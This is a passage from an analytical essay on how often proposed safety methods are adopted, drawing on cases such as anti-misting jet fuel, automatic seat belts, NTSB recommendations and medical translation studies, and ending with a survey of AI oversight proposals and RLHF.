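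The leading additive was FM-9, whose very long molecules keep fuel from breaking into mist. The FAA ran more than 300 tests on a rig that spilled fuel from a wing into a fast stream of air. Yaffee reported that FM-9 at a concentration of 0.3 per cent prevented fireballs at speeds up to 150 knots and gave some protection up to 200. The results agreed well with those of tests in which the FAA used a catapult to crash surplus military aircraft.

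Airlines had reasons to object to the additive even if it worked. It could clog filters, and modern engines ran inefficiently on the treated fuel, so each engine needed a degrader, a device that broke down the additive just before the fuel burned. The degraders used energy, some pumps needed redesigning, and airports would have had to mix in the additive as they fuelled each aircraft.

On 1 December 1984, the FAA and NASA deliberately crashed an old Boeing 720 in the California desert. NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009) describes more than four years of preparation, including 14 flights with safety pilots on board. On the last flight, a pilot on the ground controlled the plane, which carried 76,000 pounds of treated fuel and no people. The plane was meant to land with its wheels up and its wings level, so that eight steel posts would slice open the wings but leave the cabin intact.

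Instead, the left wing hit the ground first, short of the posts, and the aircraft swung round and slid at an angle of about 45 degrees. One post struck an engine on the right wing, and the leaking fuel caught fire at once. The right wing broke off and a fireball engulfed the cabin. Firefighters took more than an hour to put out the fire completely.

People drew different conclusions from the crash test. In April 1985 FAA head Donald Engen told reporters that the fuel had made the fire less hot, but that the test had revealed unpredictable circumstances in which it could not prevent a fire. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Data From Crash-Landing Test Cited*, he put off any proposal to require the fuel until the FAA had analysed the data. Hayduk (1986), in *Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration*, called the test a setback but said it was much more severe than planned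 and that specialists generally considered it unrepresentative of the crashes for which the fuel was intended. Much of the spilled fuel had already passed through the degraders and lost its protection. Yaffee still thought the goal was achievable with more development and saw no insurmountable technical problems.

The FAA nevertheless gave up its plans to require the additive. NASA's account, written 25 years after the crash, says simply that the full-scale test showed the fuel was ineffective.

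Yaffee was reporting on his own agency's programme, which is a reason to discount some of his optimism. But a single crash that did not go as planned is weak evidence that the additive would fail in the kind of accident it was designed for. Real accidents are also unpredictable, so a fuel that helps only when a crash goes as planned is less useful than the rig tests suggested. The fairest entry for the additive in a list of outcomes would be "abandoned, merit unresolved".

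The Boeing also carried new seats, fire-resistant cabin materials and burn-resistant windows. According to NASA, data from those experiments helped the FAA write new rules on fire prevention. Someone writing a history of cabin materials could therefore describe the crash as a success.

### Belts that fastened themselves

After Congress banned the interlock requirement, NHTSA returned to automatic protection. According to a timeline from LSU Law, the Carter administration issued a rule requiring it, but the Reagan administration withdrew the rule in 1981 because carmakers planned to comply with automatic belts that people could detach. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not properly justified the withdrawal.

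A new rule in July 1984 required automatic protection in 10 per cent of cars from model year 1987, rising to all cars made after 1 September 1989. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic belts. In a later Supreme Court brief, the U.S. Department of Justice explained that the government had allowed this choice partly because it feared a public backlash like the one the interlock had provoked.

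The most popular automatic belts had a motor. When the driver turned on the ignition, the motor slid the top of the shoulder belt back along a rail above the door, drawing the belt across the driver's chest. Cheaper versions were attached to the door and moved into place when it closed. The table gives estimates from NHTSA's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Occupant Protection* (1992), which compares the risk of death with that in a car with ordinary belts in 1983, when 14 per cent of drivers wore them.

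| Equipment | Drivers using the belt, 1991 | Reduction in risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Motorised shoulder belt, cannot be detached | 97% | 16% |
| Motorised shoulder belt, can be detached | 91% | 7% (not significant) |
| Door-mounted shoulder belt | 74% | 8% (not significant) |
| Door-mounted lap and shoulder belt | 64% | 10% |
| Driver airbag with ordinary belt | 57% | 23% |

Motorised belts got almost everyone to wear a shoulder belt, but people had to fasten the separate lap belt by hand, and in a North Carolina survey only 29 per cent did. Someone without a lap belt can slide under the shoulder belt in a crash.

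Two years later, with more data, Kahane (1994), in *Fatality Reduction by Automatic Occupant Protection in the United States*, put the reduction at 11 to 19 per cent for the four types of automatic belt and again at 23 per cent for airbags with ordinary belts. These figures flatter the equipment, because over the same ten years many more people started to buckle up by hand. Kahane worked out the effect of that change alone. He estimated that people wore ordinary belts in 7.25 per cent of potentially fatal crashes in 1983 and would have worn them in 38 per cent in 1993. A belt cuts the risk of death by 45 per cent, so the average risk, compared with wearing no belt, was:

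1983: 1 − 0.45 × 0.0725 = 0.967

1993: 1 − 0.45 × 0.38 = 0.829

The second figure is 14.3 per cent lower than the first, so cars with ordinary belts and no automatic equipment became about that much safer simply because more people used the belts. On these estimates, the best automatic belt added about five percentage points to this gain, and the worst was slightly less safe than an ordinary belt.

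Carmakers soon abandoned automatic belts. Motorists found them cumbersome, some of the belts were unreliable, and people who had got into the habit of buckling up no longer needed them. State laws that carmakers had lobbied hard for had encouraged that habit. By 1991 driver airbags had the largest share of the market for automatic protection. That year Congress required airbags for the driver and front passenger, along with ordinary belts, in all cars made after 1 September 1997.

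The automatic seat belt is a clear case of a safety method that was later replaced, and it shows how much a count of precedents depends on when it is made. Volkswagen introduced one in 1975, and carmakers fitted them widely from 1987, so a writer in 1990 could have cited them as an example of late adoption.

### The table saw rule

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood towards it by hand. SawStop's safety system, which dates from 1999, electrically detects when skin touches the blade and stops it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household products, began work on a rule for table saws on 11 October 2011 and proposed one on 12 May 2017.

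The proposal set a test and left the choice of technology open. A probe standing in for a finger would approach the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the blade could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. The saw would therefore have to stop the blade or pull it away within about 3.5 thousandths of a second of contact, during which a blade spinning at 4,000 revolutions a minute makes less than a quarter of a turn. SawStop had been selling saws with its system for years, so the CPSC was asking for something that already existed.

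Competition was a long-running objection to a table saw safety rule because SawStop held important patents and rival toolmakers feared that a rule would leave them dependent on the company. The CPSC published a revised proposal on 1 November 2023, and Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reported that people in the trade had expected the rule to take effect soon. But on 20 August 2025 the agency, under new leadership, announced that it was dropping the proposal. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* criticizes rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice or reduce competition. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* reported that consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty" and predicted more amputations.

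The formal withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025. In the Federal Register notice (2025), the CPSC said only that it does not intend to issue a final rule and that any future attempt would have to start with a new proposal. It did not find that the saws fail to protect fingers. As of 2026, no federal rule requires the device, but people can still buy saws that have it. Like Ada, the device is still in niche use after the rule for it was abandoned.

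### When doctors test what they already do

Car regulators tested the interlock only in rental cars before requiring it, and measured its effect in people's own cars afterwards. Doctors also sometimes adopt a treatment on thin evidence, and a large trial later shows it to be useless or harmful. Researchers call this a medical reversal.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) published the largest count in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*. They went through more than 3,000 randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, from *JAMA* and *The Lancet* (2003 to 2017) and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2011 to 2017). They looked for trials in which an established practice did no better than an older or simpler one, or than doing nothing. They then searched for later reviews of the evidence and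 dropped the cases they contradicted.

Many of the 3,000 trials tested new treatments rather than established practices, so 13 per cent (396 of 3,000) is not the share of medical practice that fails. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013), an earlier count by some of the same researchers, found a much higher rate of reversal among trials of established practices. Of 363 such trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010, 146 (40 per cent) reversed the practice, 138 (38 per cent) upheld it and 79 (22 per cent) were inconclusive.

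Researchers are more likely to test a practice if they already doubt it, so the 40 per cent failure rate among tested practices does not apply to established practices as a whole. Suppose doctors have 1,000 established practices, of which 100 are useless. If researchers test 60 of the useless ones and 90 of the others, 40 per cent of the tested practices fail, although only 10 per cent of all practices are useless. Leading journals may add to the distortion by preferring surprising results. A fair estimate of the overall rate would require testing a random sample of established practices.

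One reversed practice, putting babies to sleep on their fronts, was purely a safety measure. Books on baby care recommended it for decades, partly so that a baby who vomited would not choke. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert and colleagues (2005) compared the advice given since 1940 with the evidence available at each date. By 1970, studies showed that babies who slept on their fronts had about three times the odds of sudden death of those who slept on their backs. Some books kept recommending front sleeping until 1988. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that a proper review of the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

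Campaigns in the early 1990s advised parents to put babies to sleep on their backs. This advice would fit well on a list of safety methods adopted late, since the evidence for it was already about twenty years old. But a list of late successes would leave out a harmful safety method from the same history that people had widely adopted.

### The rate for sound methods

An adoption rate for all proposed safety methods may understate how often good ones are adopted, because it also counts methods that people should never have adopted. For example, if half of 100 proposed methods are sound, the rate still counts the 50 unsound ones.

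| | Adopted | Not adopted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound methods | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Unsound methods | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| All methods | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The overall adoption rate is 25 per cent, but the rate for sound methods is 40 per cent. A funder who can recognise a sound method in advance should use the 40 per cent figure. A fifth of the adopted methods do not work, so adoption does not prove that a method is sound.

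The adoption rate for sound methods cannot exceed the overall adoption rate divided by the share of proposals that are sound. Here that limit is 25/50, or 50 per cent, and it is reached only if every adopted method is sound. If the overall rate were 5 per cent, with half the proposals still sound, the limit would be 10 per cent. A low overall rate therefore means a low rate for sound methods too, unless most proposals are unsound.

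Sound safety methods are not necessarily more likely to survive than unsound ones. Regulators kept a seat-belt reminder that did not measurably increase belt use, but they lost an interlock that did. People also resist methods that interfere with what they want to do, and an ineffective method may interfere less.

### Whether good methods win in the end

A defender of the precedents can reply that the failures do not matter, because good methods are eventually adopted and only bad ones stay abandoned. If so, a researcher with a sound method for overseeing AI only needs to wait for it to be adopted.

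The automatic belt supports the reply. It was replaced by a combination that, on Kahane's estimates, saved more lives, and NHTSA measured the difference while both were on sale. The saw device and the interlock are harder to explain this way. In 2026 the saw device was 27 years old and still not required, and regulators have been unable to require interlocks since 1974.

The defender could argue, with some justification, that the interlock was not a good method because people hated it. The Transportation Research Board points out that a device can lose all its effect if it annoys people enough to disable it or have it banned. But if a method has to be acceptable to people to count as good, the claim that good methods are eventually accepted is nearly circular. "In the end" also needs a deadline before anyone can test the claim, because otherwise a defender can always say that an unadopted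 method has not won yet.

Correcting for survivorship bias also requires judging a method's merit independently of what later happened to it. Hindsight can easily distort that judgement. In 1986, specialists thought the Boeing crash had been an unfair test of anti-misting fuel, but in 2009, long after the fuel had been abandoned, NASA described it as ineffective without mentioning that reservation. Judgements made before the outcome was known avoid this problem, and some exist. A committee praised anti-misting fuel in 1978, and the National Research Council judged Ada superior for some military systems when most programmers were using other languages.

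Early judgements can still be wrong. In the rental car trial before the interlock rule, 56 per cent of drivers with interlocks wore belts, compared with about 50 per cent of those with buzzers, so the interlock seemed to add little. In private cars, the interlock roughly doubled belt use and the buzzer did almost nothing. The trial made the buzzer look far more effective than it was, probably because people seldom tamper with a car they have rented for a few days.

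A better test would be to give experts the evidence available at some past date, with names and later events removed, and ask them to rate every method proposed by then. If the reply is right, we should find that people adopted most of the highly rated methods by the deadline and few of the others.

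## Studies that follow complete lists of proposals

To find out whether people eventually adopt good safety methods, researchers need a complete list of proposals from some past date. A forward study starts with such a list and records what became of every entry. The list is complete before anyone looks at the outcomes, so a method's success or failure cannot affect whether it is included. Roger Schell's four candidates for an A1 rating were a very short list of this kind.

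Researchers can also compile the list decades later, provided they use a selection rule that doesn't depend on later outcomes. For example, they can collect every paper from the journals of 1979 that promised a new treatment, including those since forgotten.

A forward study gives a true success rate, but only for its own list. The rate depends on the point of entry, which is the stage at which a method joins the list, anywhere from first idea to official recommendation. It also depends on how long the researchers waited and what they counted as success. Because these choices differ, the rates below range from 1 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

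### Recommendations after transport accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. It does not make rules, so it sends recommendations to those who could act on them, such as regulators, manufacturers and unions. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, it has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967 and monitors each one until it is closed, which usually takes several years.

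One recommendation followed the crash of a seaplane near Mutiny Bay, Washington, in September 2022, which killed all ten people on board. A lock ring was missing from a mechanism that moves part of the tail, so the mechanism came unscrewed in flight. The manufacturer has since changed its manual, and mechanics must now fit a new ring whenever they repair the mechanism or take it apart. The board closed this recommendation and two related ones in April 2026.

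The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* (2009) gives an acceptance rate for every year from 1988 to 2008. The rate ranges only from 80.5 to 82.5 per cent, probably because it is a running total since 1967.

"Acceptance" is a looser term than it sounds. By one count made after 2005, the board had sent 6,640 recommendations to agencies of the Department of Transportation, including the FAA and NHTSA. The table groups them by status, as defined in the NTSB's *Status Explanation*.

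| Status | Number | Treatment in the acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed: recipient took the recommended action, or an acceptable alternative | 4,481 | Accepted |
| Open: recipient plans acceptable action | 419 | Accepted |
| Closed: unacceptable action | 972 | Refused |
| Open: unacceptable response | 124 | Refused |
| Closed: reconsidered, superseded or no longer applicable | 526 | Left out |
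| Open: board awaits a response | 118 | Left out |

acceptance rate = (4,481 + 419) / (4,481 + 419 + 972 + 124) = 4,900 / 5,996 = 81.7%

This matches the rate the board published for the group, and the same formula reproduces its separate rates for the FAA and the Coast Guard. The formula counts a recommendation as a success even if the recipient has only promised to act on it. Recipients had completed acceptable action on 67 per cent of the 6,640 recommendations. If every open case ended well, that share would rise to 77 per cent. The published rate would still be higher because the board leaves 526 closed recommendations out of the calculation.

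There are good reasons to leave some of them out. The board marks a recommendation "reconsidered" if, for example, the recipient convinces it that the action would not work, would create other problems or was already in place. "Superseded" means that a newer recommendation contains the necessary parts of the old one, so the idea has not been dropped. A recommendation is "no longer applicable" if later events, such as the company closing, have made it irrelevant. Leaving out mistaken proposals brings the figure closer to an adoption rate for sound methods. But someone with a new idea cannot be sure it is sound, so the 67 per cent is the better guide for them.

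These distinctions are easy to overlook. AIN's *NTSB* (2007), a short item in the aviation press, reported that 82 per cent of more than 12,100 recommendations "have been implemented". Sweedler, a former NTSB official, had earlier reported that recipients accepted and implemented over 80 per cent of the nearly 9,000 issued between 1967 and 1995. Roggow (2025) cites this figure in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* and considers a new full examination of the outcomes overdue.

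Congress's auditor, GAO, sorted the recommendations by year of issue, so readers can follow each year's list forward from that year. The table shows GAO's figures summed across all types of transport.

| Year of issue | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Open in June 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 279 (79%) | 48 (14%) | 25 (7%) |
| 1999 | 188 (75%) | 17 (7%) | 47 (19%) |
| 2001 | 100 (58%) | 0 | 71 (42%) |
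| 2005 | 8 (7%) | 0 | 101 (93%) |

By June 2006 the board had closed 100 of the recommendations issued in 2001, all as acceptable, so a study of closed cases alone would have found no refusals. The 1996 list had been out for five more years, and 15 per cent of its closed cases were refusals. The difference is more likely because refusals take longer to record than because the 2001 recommendations were easier to carry out. The board can close a case as soon as the recipient complies, but if the recipient refuses, it keeps arguing until it sees no point in continuing.

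GAO also reported that 88 per cent of the closed recommendations issued since 1996 had ended acceptably. But the board had closed only 68 per cent of the recommendations it had issued in that period, so about 60 per cent of the total had ended acceptably. GAO had no category for reconsidered or superseded recommendations and must have counted them in its other categories, so all these percentages are slightly uncertain.

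The 1996 list also allows a rough test of late adoption. After about ten years, recipients had not carried out 73 of the 352 recommendations. The board had given up on 48 of these, and 25 were still open. Unless someone revived one of the 48, at most those 25 could still become late successes. Adoption was common on this list, but most of it happened within a decade.

The board judges success by what the recipient does, and that action may be only on paper. It closed one of the seaplane recommendations after the manufacturer sent operators a warning about unapproved seals. The board can also be strict. After an airliner crashed in Kentucky in 2006 while trying to take off from the wrong runway, the board wanted all types of commercial aircraft to carry equipment that warns pilots of this mistake. The FAA acted on this for airlines but not for other flights for hire, and the board closed the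 case as unacceptable.

That example comes from *Up in the Air*, a journalistic investigation by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues into 1,396 recommendations that the board had sent to the FAA since 2000. Nearly a quarter had ended in unacceptable action or given way to a newer recommendation. The word "cost" appeared in the correspondence on 90 of those with an unacceptable response. The board does not have to weigh the cost of its recommendations, but the FAA has to justify the cost of its major rules. In an example from GAO, the FAA rejected a 1999 recommendation on flight recorders because it could not justify the cost of two complete systems in each aircraft.

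In 2025 the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, so 88 per cent of these closures were acceptable. It also issued 131 new recommendations that year. Dividing 67 by 131 would not give a success rate, because most closures concern recommendations from earlier years, and because the board counts a closure once for every recipient but a new recommendation only once.

Roggow notes that the board kept a "Most Wanted List" of unresolved safety problems from 1990 to 2023, and now publishes a monthly "spotlight" on recommendations that recipients have carried out. Someone who knew only the spotlight would be relying on another list that includes only successes.

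### Promising findings from the laboratory

By the time the NTSB issues a recommendation, investigators have already identified a problem, chosen a remedy and worked out who could apply it. Medical researchers have followed ideas from a much earlier stage. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six major basic science journals for every article that clearly stated that its technology could lead to a new way of treating or preventing disease, and found 101.

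By October 2002, about 19 to 24 years later, 27 of the 101 findings had led to a published randomised trial, and 19 of those had at least one trial with a favourable result. Five were in licensed clinical use, and doctors used only one of them extensively.

Five out of 101 is 5 per cent, but the sample is small, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.6 to 11.2 per cent. If the true rate were below that range, the chance of five or more successes would be less than 1 in 40. If it were above, the chance of five or fewer would be just as small. For the single treatment in wide use, the interval runs from almost zero to about 5 per cent. These intervals allow only for chance, not for the possibility that the early 1980s were an unusually good or bad time for medical discoveries.

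Findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to do so later. This is evidence, at least in medicine, against the strong form of the argument from late adoption, which is that neglected methods will eventually be taken up. However, the follow-up was too short to detect a revival after thirty or forty years, such as that of formal verification.

Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of testing in humans. Findings with an industry author moved to clinical testing about eight times as fast as the others (95 per cent interval 3 to 19). Companies may have chosen the better findings, or they may have had the money and motive to continue.

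In *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, Ioannidis (2006) describes a study of 1,026 agents that researchers had tested in animals as stroke treatments. The agents that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that did not. People were therefore not picking the agents with the best results at this stage, which is a problem for the view that good methods win in the end.

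### Treatments tested in animals

In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) followed ideas from a slightly later stage. They collected 367 treatments for 54 diseases from 122 reviews. For each treatment, they looked for the first animal study, the first human study, the first randomised trial, approval by the American drug regulator, and recommendations in British and Swiss medical guidelines.

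For 281 of the 367 treatments, at least ten years had passed since the first animal study. Of these 281, 50 per cent had reached a human study of some kind, 40 per cent a randomised trial and 5 per cent approval. The figures for all 367 were slightly lower, at 45, 36 and 4 per cent, possibly because some of the newer treatments had not had enough time to progress.

The study's list comes from reviews of how well animal research carries over to humans, so this is not strictly a forward study. Ineichen and colleagues warn that people may write such reviews more often in fields where some treatments have already succeeded, which would make the rates too high. In 49 cases the first human trial came before the first animal study, so the animal work cannot have led to the trial.

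Approval rates also differed widely between fields. Treatments for diseases of the circulatory system, including stroke, made up 166 of the 281, and only 1 per cent of them won approval. For cancer treatments the rate was 20 per cent, though there were only 15 of them. Without the circulatory diseases, the overall approval rate would have been about 10 per cent instead of 5.

Ineichen and colleagues suggest that the steep drop between trials and approval may occur because strict requirements hold back many valuable treatments, or because the animal studies and early human trials are too weak to show which treatments work. They lean towards the second explanation, partly because results got worse as the tests became more rigorous. Among the treatments with the most animal research, 79 per cent of animal studies were positive, compared with 62 per cent of clinical studies and 50 per cent of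 randomised trials. If they are right, many of the treatments that were never approved did not work, rather than being good treatments that people ignored.

### Every biomedical paper of 1995

The broadest list, with almost no entry requirement, is all the articles from 1995 in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (Hutchins, Davis and colleagues, 2019) tracked them for 20 years. By the end, 25 per cent had been cited by at least one clinical trial or guideline. The share was 30.4 per cent for papers about humans and 14.1 per cent for papers on fundamental science.

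A citation is a very weak kind of success, because a trial report may cite a paper for background or to disagree with it, and the trial itself may fail. Hutchins and colleagues compare these citations to "shots on goal", most of which do not directly improve anyone's health. The 25 per cent is therefore the share of papers that had some visible contact with clinical research, and the share that changed medical practice must be much smaller.

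They also trained a computer model to predict, from the first two years of data, whether a clinical article would ever cite a paper. The model was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for a model that always predicted "no". This modest improvement suggests that a paper's early reception gives some information about its later use.

### The missing count of hospital safety practices

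Most of the items on these medical lists are treatments or general research, not safety methods. *Making Health Care Safer* (Shojania, Duncan, McDonald and others, 2001), a report for the US government, has an obvious list to follow. It reviewed the evidence for nearly 80 practices intended to protect patients from harm. Someone could now count the practices that hospitals use routinely, those they tried and dropped, and those they never took up. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

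AHRQ, the federal agency behind the report, had published two successors by 2020. Their purpose is to help hospitals and officials decide which practices to prioritise, not to trace what became of the original list.

A count that recorded adoption only as yes or no would hide many partial successes. *Rapid response systems, antibiotic stewardship and medication reconciliation* reviews 159 studies of three practices that hospitals use in many countries, and notes that many safety practices are only partly established in routine care.

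Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014), in *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, came closer to following a complete list of proposals forward. They studied 289 recommendations from 55 investigations of incidents at a Swedish university hospital between 2008 and 2010. However, they aimed to learn what helps staff carry out a recommendation, and the office of the hospital's chief medical officer had selected the investigations, so the list may not represent all the hospital's recommendations.

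### Where the 17-year figure comes from

People often say that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice. That delay is measured only on research that did reach practice, and delays measured this way don't show how many ideas never do.

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, found 23 studies of delays in health research, few of them comparable. Three had arrived at 17 years, but *How long does biomedical research take?* points out that they covered different, though overlapping, parts of the process. One team added up delays from several other studies to estimate the time from original research to use in practice. Another estimated the figure from a graph of research on the care of newborn babies. Morris and colleagues found that only one of the 23 studies followed research as far as its use in practice.

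Several of the studies worked backwards from a success. Comroe and Dripps, for example, started with the ten leading advances in heart and lung medicine and surgery since the 1940s and looked for the research behind them. They traced the research behind the electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, back 306 years.

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues have done both kinds of study. In 2008 they took treatments with at least one highly cited paper (more than 1,000 citations) and searched for the first description of each. The median time from first description to highly cited paper was 24 years, and half the delays were between 14 and 44 years. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* recounts that they opened that article with their earlier count of 101 findings, only five of which had reached licensed use. A reader who skipped the opening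 could take 24 years as the normal wait for a new idea, although the median leaves out ideas that never led to a highly cited paper.

Ineichen and colleagues found that treatments that won approval took a median of 10 years to get there from the first animal study, and the longest took 34. But they could not calculate a median time to the first human study for all 367 treatments, because fewer than half had reached one.

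Longer delays reduce the return on research spending. Morris and colleagues describe a calculation in which the health benefits of British research on heart and circulatory disease returned 9 per cent a year on the money spent if the delay was 17 years, 13 per cent if it was 10 years, and 6 per cent if it was 25 years. Delays can shrink when the need is urgent. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years.

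### Why the rates differ so much

| List | Point of entry | Follow-up | Definition of success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, Department of Transportation agencies | Official recommendation | Up to about 40 years | Accepted, including promises | 82% |
| NTSB, same list | Official recommendation | Up to about 40 years | Acceptable action completed | 67% |
| GAO, NTSB list for 1996 | Official recommendation | About 10 years | Closed as acceptable | 79% |
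| Ineichen and colleagues | Treatment tested in animals | At least 10 years | Any human study | 50% |
| Ineichen and colleagues | Treatment tested in animals | At least 10 years | Randomised trial | 40% |
| Ineichen and colleagues | Treatment tested in animals | At least 10 years | Approval | 5% |
| Hutchins and colleagues | Any biomedical paper | 20 years | Citation by a trial or guideline | 25% |
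| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | Promising laboratory finding | 19 to 24 years | Randomised trial | 27% |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | Promising laboratory finding | 19 to 24 years | Favourable randomised trial | 19% |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | Promising laboratory finding | 19 to 24 years | Licensed use | 5% |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | Promising laboratory finding | 19 to 24 years | Wide use | 1% |

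Length of follow-up explains little of the spread in rates, since the list with the lowest rate was followed for about twice as long as the NTSB's list for 1996. The definition of success explains more. The same 101 findings have a success rate of 27 per cent if success means reaching a trial, but 1 per cent if it means wide use.

The stage at which a list starts has a similar effect. If the researchers had started theirs later, for instance with only those of the 101 findings that already had a randomised trial, the history would be the same but the rates would be higher. The next table assumes that every licensed treatment had a favourable trial first.

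| Start of the list | Reached a favourable trial | Reached licensed use | Reached wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 laboratory findings | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| 27 findings with a randomised trial | 70% | 19% | 4% |
| 19 findings with a favourable trial | – | 26% | 5% |
| 5 licensed treatments | – | – | 20% |

The third row also roughly shows what happens to sound methods, because a favourable trial is some evidence that a treatment works. About three quarters of these findings still had no licensed use, but some of the trials were probably wrong. Ioannidis calculates that if one idea is true for every ten that are false, a significant result from a small trial has a 28 per cent chance of being true.

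An NTSB recommendation has passed most of these stages before anyone counts it. An accident has shown the danger, investigators have settled on a remedy, and the board has chosen a recipient able to act. Any remedies that investigators considered and dropped are not on the list. Many of the recommended changes are also small, such as a new line in a manual, and the board accepts alternatives that meet the same objective. A rate of about 80 per cent under these conditions is compatible with a rate of 5 per cent or less for ideas at an early stage.

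A paper that proposes a method of scalable oversight, such as debate, is much more like a laboratory finding than an NTSB recommendation. It may show that the idea is promising under simplified conditions, but no company has to respond to it. The lists that start from papers are therefore the closest match, followed by the treatments tested in animals. The method in an average paper might be less likely to be adopted than the 101 findings, which came from papers in major journals whose authors had already claimed a practical use. But an oversight method might be more likely to be adopted than a drug, because an AI company can try one on its own models without years of human trials or a licence.

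The best comparison changes as a method advances. If a regulator asked a particular company to use a well-tested oversight method, and kept asking until the company answered, the NTSB's record would become the more relevant comparison.

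## AI safety methods so far, and the case for research not yet in use

Some proposals for overseeing AI are now old enough to follow forward in a small study. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compared eleven plans, as they stood on 29 May 2020, for making very capable AI systems safe. At that time, no one could know which plans companies would use.

Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left some existing proposals off the list and concentrated on leading candidates. The listed proposals were therefore already further along than the average research paper.

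### Eleven proposals from 2020

Most of the plans combine a few ideas, one of which is amplification. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of an AI model, for example by splitting the question into easier parts for the model to answer. Engineers then train the model to give the same answer by itself. The improved model can help the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

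Transparency tools let people inspect what happens inside a model. An overseer, usually a person assisted by a model, can use them to look for deception or other dangerous behaviour. In intermittent oversight, the overseer inspects the model at intervals. In relaxed adversarial training, the overseer estimates the risk of catastrophe throughout training, and the training process pushes that estimate down.

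| Proposal | How it would work | Use in leading models by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | A model learns by trial and error in a setting that rewards honesty, cooperation and accepting correction; people then inspect it | Parts in use |
| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | The model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help | Unknown |
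| Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | The same, with risk estimates throughout training | Unknown |
| Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training | The model learns to give answers that an assisted person approves of | Unknown |
| Microscope AI | Developers train a model only to predict, then study its internals and use what it has learned themselves | Not the basis of leading models |
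| STEM AI | The model learns only science, engineering and mathematics, so that it does not learn to model people | Not the basis of leading models |
| Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools | The model learns one kind of task from human feedback and stops in unfamiliar situations; people inspect it | Parts in use |
| Recursive reward modelling with relaxed adversarial training | Each model helps people give feedback to the next one | Unknown |
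| Debate with transparency tools | Two copies of a model argue before a human judge and can inspect each other's internals | Unknown |
| Amplification with an added reward and relaxed adversarial training | The model learns to imitate an assisted person and to help that person succeed at a task | Unknown |
| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning, with relaxed adversarial training | A question-answering model learns to explain a separate trial-and-error learner, which the developers then discard | Unknown |

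The seven unknown entries all depend on AI systems helping people produce or judge answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that methods for helping people judge complex work had limited reliability, and that the public does not know how far developers use such methods to train the most advanced models. The classification is based on that report and on Anthropic's publications, so disclosures by OpenAI or Google could change it.

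Automated help is easier to see in testing than in training. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its best-aligned model so far on an "automated behavioral audit". But testing a finished model this way differs from training it on the judgements of a person who had automated help.

Microscope AI and STEM AI are easier to classify because each would restrict what a company could sell. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 lists gains in coding, using computers and long professional tasks. Microscope AI would avoid building agents that do such work. Specialised models for problems such as protein folding resemble STEM AI, but Hubinger's plan was to use them instead of more general systems.

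The plans marked "parts in use" have also not been carried out in full. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, and Anthropic inspects the internals of some models, but Hubinger's plan was to imitate the evolutionary pressures that made humans cooperative. Developers also train models on human feedback, but they do not confine their main models to one kind of task.

None of the eleven is therefore confirmed to be in use as a complete plan. The adoption rate could be anywhere from zero to 64 per cent, depending on how many of the seven plans whose use is unknown are in fact used by companies. The range also depends on what counts as one method. Five of the plans are versions of amplification, and Hubinger describes recursive reward modelling as effectively another. Counting these six as one method leaves six methods in total, two of them with unknown use, and lowers the maximum rate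 to 33 per cent.

### Training on human feedback

One part of narrow reward modelling has become standard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers. Developers train a reward model to predict these judgements, then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, mainly for video games and simulated robots. OpenAI researchers applied it to language models in 2019 and used it in 2022 to train them to follow instructions. The method reached a mass product in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, almost five and a half years after the 2017 work and about three years after its first use on language models. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described it as the principal approach to fine-tuning,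 the stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training.

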